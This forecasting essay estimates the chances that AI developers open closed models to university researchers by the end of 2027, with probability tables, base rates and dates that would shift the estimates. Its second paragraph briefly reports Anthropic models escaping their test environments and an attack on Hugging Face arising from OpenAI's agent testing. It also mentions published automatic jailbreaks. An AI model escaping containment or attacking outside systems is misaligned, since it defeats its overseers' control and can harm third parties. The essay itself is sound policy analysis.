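Developers fear that evaluators will leak secrets and that published attacks will help criminals. Neither has caused much documented harm. No evaluator is publicly known to have leaked a developer's weights or passed one company's methods to another. The worst known loss from an evaluator's mistake is the theft of METR's API key, which exposed only public models.

Accidents during tests have been more serious. Anthropic models escaped from their test environments during work with an outside testing partner, but the attack on Hugging Face, which involved far more agents, came from OpenAI's own testing. The danger comes from running capable agents without adequate isolation, whoever employs the tester, so a developer that refused all outside testers would still face most of it.

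In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere released code that generated jailbreaks automatically, and some of these worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. The method for extracting training data became public four months later. No well-documented serious crime has since been traced to either. This is weak evidence that publishing attacks is safe, because criminals rarely explain where they learned a technique, and a developer that discovered such a case might keep it quiet. Models were also much less capable in 2023, so a similar jailbreak today could do more damage.

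The record on leaks is short as well. If ten evaluators had each had deep access and none had leaked anything, that would show with 95% confidence only that the leak rate is below about 26% per evaluator. The absence of known leaks is therefore consistent with the 1% risk assumed earlier for vetted specialists, but also with a risk many times higher.

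## Putting probabilities on the outcomes

In 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI could both truthfully announce more access for researchers without letting any professor test an unreleased model. The table therefore splits the forecast into five statements that an observer could judge true or false on December 31, 2027, about 13 months away. "Developer" means Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. The final probabilities are judgments, and each range shows how far a well-informed person could reasonably disagree.

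| Statement | Starting point | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least one developer runs an open-application program that gives university researchers more than public access and lets them publish | 30% | 25% | 12–40% |
| 2. At least three of the five developers have a written legal safe harbor that covers model behavior | 16% | 12% | 5–25% |
| 3. A developer names a university team as an embedded evaluator | 42% | 20% | 10–35% |
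| 4. A law in force compels developers to let academics test closed models | Under 5% | 2% | 1–5% |
| 5. A major access program closes or becomes narrower | 73% | 80% | 65–90% |

### An open program for universities

Statement 1 is true only if a program offers something customers can't buy, such as a helpful-only model or raw chains of thought, and the developer can't block a paper. Credits for public models don't count, and neither do the vetted cybersecurity programs, whose users are allowed to test other software but not the model's own safeguards.

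None of the five developers is known to run such a program, although the demand for one is old. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) surveyed pre-release access, subsidized credits, appeals and safe harbors more than two years ago.

Social media gives a rough base rate. Two programs that let academics apply for data and publish freely, Social Science One and Twitter's academic track, began between 2016 and 2021. That rate of one every three years implies a 30% chance of at least one in 13 months. This is probably a little high, because it leaves out the years when no such program began.

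The other way to estimate the probability is step by step, starting with Anthropic. It has perhaps a 25% chance of having a suitable program running by the deadline. It has admitted evaluators more readily than its rivals, and it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for published criteria. But it already gets most of the benefit from a few specialists, and it has announced no open call. If it did open a program, academics would probably be eligible (80%), though strict security rules could exclude them. If they were eligible, there is perhaps a 60% chance that they could publish without the company's approval. Anthropic doesn't ask researchers to get approval under its credit program, but it redacted heavily when METR worked with internal evidence. The chance of all three is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 12%.

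| Developer | Program offered | Academics eligible | Publication allowed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 80% | 60% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Google | 15% | 80% | 50% | 6% |
| Meta | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4% |
| xAI | 5% | 80% | 50% | 2% |

OpenAI has a lower probability for publication because its 2025 contract terms required written approval. The other three companies have lower probabilities for the first step because none is known to have an embedded evaluator yet.

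If the five developers decided independently, the chance that at least one would open a program would be 1 − (0.88 × 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.98), or 30%. But they copy each other, and the European Commission could press several of them at once. In the extreme case, the other four would open a program only if Anthropic did, and the chance of at least one would fall to Anthropic's 12%.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a favorable year, and that every developer's probability is three times the figure in the table in a favorable year and a third of it in any other year. Each developer's average probability still matches the table. The chance of at least one program is then 70% in a favorable year and 11% otherwise, which averages 26%. This is close to the base rate from social media, so 25% seems a reasonable estimate. The estimate depends most on the first column,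 because halving every figure in it would roughly halve the result.

### The other four statements

**Safe harbors.** If each of the five developers independently had a 30% chance of promising not to sue, about the rate in the Fortune 100, the chance that at least three would do so would be 16%. Correlation between their decisions raises this figure, because several companies have to act. It would be 30% if all five made the same choice.

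But the Fortune 100 took over 20 years to reach that rate, and in the 33 months since the open letter, only OpenAI is known to have extended its promise to some research on model behavior. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, has long advocated a safe harbor for people who study social media platforms, yet Facebook closed the NYU researchers' accounts. But HackerOne has written a template that any developer can adopt, and the EU's Code already commits most of the five not to retaliate against evaluators, though signing it doesn't count here because each developer can decide which evaluators to accept. Apart from the short time left, these considerations roughly offset each other, so 12% seems about right.

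**A developer names a university as an evaluator.** Anthropic and OpenAI have named six organizations as evaluators, none of them a university. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a one in eight chance that the next will be a university. If developers name five more by the deadline, the rule gives a 42% chance (5/12) that at least one will be a university.

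The rule doesn't account for universities' teaching schedules and need to publish, which lower the figure. One reason for hope is the AI Evaluator Forum letter's request that developers embed several organizations with expertise in different areas of risk. A developer that wanted to study its chatbot's effects on teenagers would find much of the relevant expertise in universities. The statement would be true if a university center had its own agreement, but not if a professor joined METR's team.

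**Compulsory access.** The 2% is the probability of a law that lets academics test the model itself. It would be above 90% if the definition also included access to the ChatGPT data that vetted researchers can soon request under the EU's Digital Services Act.

No such law is close in the United States. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that are more ambitious. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would rely on independent verification organizations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028.

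OpenAI supports mandatory third-party review, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. California lawmakers are considering a similar measure, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An academic access clause could still be added to one of these bills, but the bill would have to pass and take effect within 13 months.

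**Closures and cuts.** CrowdTangle lasted eight years and Twitter's free academic access lasted two, so there were two closures in ten combined years of operation, or 20% a year. Academics can apply to six main programs at Anthropic and OpenAI. At the same rate, the chance that at least one closes within 13 months is 73%. A company can also shrink a program without closing it, as OpenAI did in November with its free subscriptions. That cut came too early to count, and the planned end of a pilot doesn't count either. Two closures are very few to base a rate on, but the record of 2026 justifies going a little above it.

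Statement 5 can be true even in a good year for researchers. For example, a developer might cancel its free subscriptions and spend the money on a proper testing program.

### Comparison with published forecasts

The closest published forecasts concern audits and government rules, not universities, and most predate the pledges of autumn 2026. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, the 49 forecasters put the chance that at least one model would be released without this outside testing, even by specialists, at 60%. This fits a low probability for statement 2, which needs a majority of developers to act.

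Users of Manifold, where people bet with play money, were more optimistic about a single company. In April 2026, they gave a 60% chance that an external auditor would get nearly full access to the weights of OpenAI's best model by the end of 2030 (*Will OpenAI allow near full access to the weights*). If the chance is the same every year, that works out at about 19% for the 13 months to December 2027. Statement 1 requires much less depth of access and can come true at any of five developers, but it also requires open applications and freedom to publish. An estimate of 25% is at least compatible with the market's.

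Forecasters have also had some success in predicting which labs will lag on safety. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 64% chance that a leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026. That question has since resolved yes, while the forecast for 2030 has fallen from 37% to 28%. A company without a safety team would have nobody to answer a professor's questions, so some of the five companies may stay closed to researchers even if the others let them in.

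Two smaller markets deserve little weight. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, which asks about a legally binding restriction before 2027, stood at 40% in June with about five traders. Manifold's *Will the US create an antitrust safe harbor for AI safety* stood at 41%, but it had one trader and concerns cooperation between companies, not protection for researchers. Surveys help even less. Epoch AI reviewed 421 forecasters' predictions for 2025, but the questions were about AI's abilities and its effects on the world, such as cyberattacks and revenue.

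### Three outcomes

The most likely outcome, at 58%, is that developers keep giving deep access to only **a few chosen evaluators**, while professors continue to get only credits and free subscriptions. The first sign would be a set of auditor announcements this month that names only consulting firms and familiar nonprofits. This outcome would still hold if a developer let a single university team work inside the company, because that team would be one of the few chosen evaluators.

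The public could learn a lot this way if the evaluators can publish. The quarterly reports that GovAI recommends are a useful benchmark for 2027, but they would mostly leave out bias, bad medical advice and less common languages. Academics would keep studying these topics through ordinary accounts and would move more of their work to open-weight models.

**Wider but conditional academic access** (30%) means that statement 1 or statement 2 comes true. It would probably begin with one developer letting approved universities study a narrow subject such as jailbreaks. Published criteria and written reasons for rejection would be early signs. A better sign would be a critical paper published on time by researchers whose access is then renewed. More testers would find more faults, and other groups could repeat their tests. Well-known universities would probably get access first. Most programs would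 still fail at least one of the six tests, and the chance that any developer passes all six by the deadline is about 3%.

The remaining 12% is for **retreat**, in which at least two developers cut back the specialists' access and academics gain nothing to make up for it. A leak traced to an evaluator, a government order or a change of leadership could cause this. An outsider might first notice shorter test periods, then an expected report that is never published. Universities would lose less than the specialists because they have less access to begin with, but nobody outside the developers could check their claims about their internal models.

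Which outcome occurs will affect what academics find more than whether they find anything. The chance that a university's finding leads a developer to change a model or its safeguards by the end of 2028 is perhaps 90% with a few chosen evaluators, 95% with wider access and 80% after a retreat. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 90%, mostly because academics can do so much with ordinary accounts. For findings that a customer's account could not have produced, the chances are more like 10%, 50% and 3%, and the weighted average is 21%.

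### Dates that should change the forecast

The adjustments below are also judgments, given in percentage points. Most of these events probably won't happen, so a forecaster should expect to make several small reductions and perhaps one large increase.

| Date | Event | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Companies in the White House accord are due to have hired auditors | An open call for evaluators: add 8 to statement 1 and 10 to statement 3. Only familiar names: subtract 1 and 2 |
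| January 1, 2027 | New York's and Illinois's AI laws take effect | None, because neither gives academics access |
| January 2027 | Democrats take control of Congress | None at first. If either chamber passes a bill with academic access that starts in 2027: add 3 to statement 4 |
| Mid to late January 2027 | Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI end, with a report to follow | OpenAI granted most requests for access: add 2 to statement 1. It refused most: subtract 3 |
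| Early 2027 | Transluce and OpenAI settle terms for a fuller assessment | Wider contact with staff and fewer limits on publication: add 3 to statements 1 and 3. Cancellation: add 8 to retreat |
| Around mid-March 2027 | Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI end, with two reports to follow | Reports that outsiders can check: add 2 to statement 1. No report by the end of June: add 5 to retreat |
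| Around the end of April 2027 | First decisions possible on academics' requests for ChatGPT data | An approval: add 1 to statement 1 |
| October 2027 | New copyright exemptions take effect | At most 1 for statement 2 |

Transluce and Apollo Research may both say publicly what limited their work, so a thin report from either should come with an explanation.

The forecast would change most if the European Commission told the companies that signed its Code to publish their criteria and admit more evaluators, but no date is set for this. The chance that each company offers a program might then double. Doubling the first step for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the independent calculation raises the chance of at least one program from 30% to 51%. A serious leak from any outside evaluator should roughly halve the probabilities of statements 1 and 3, even if no university was involved.

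The probabilities should also fall as time passes without news. If the chance of a new program is spread evenly over the 13 months and none has appeared by July 1, 2027, the probability of statement 1 should drop from 25% to about 13%.
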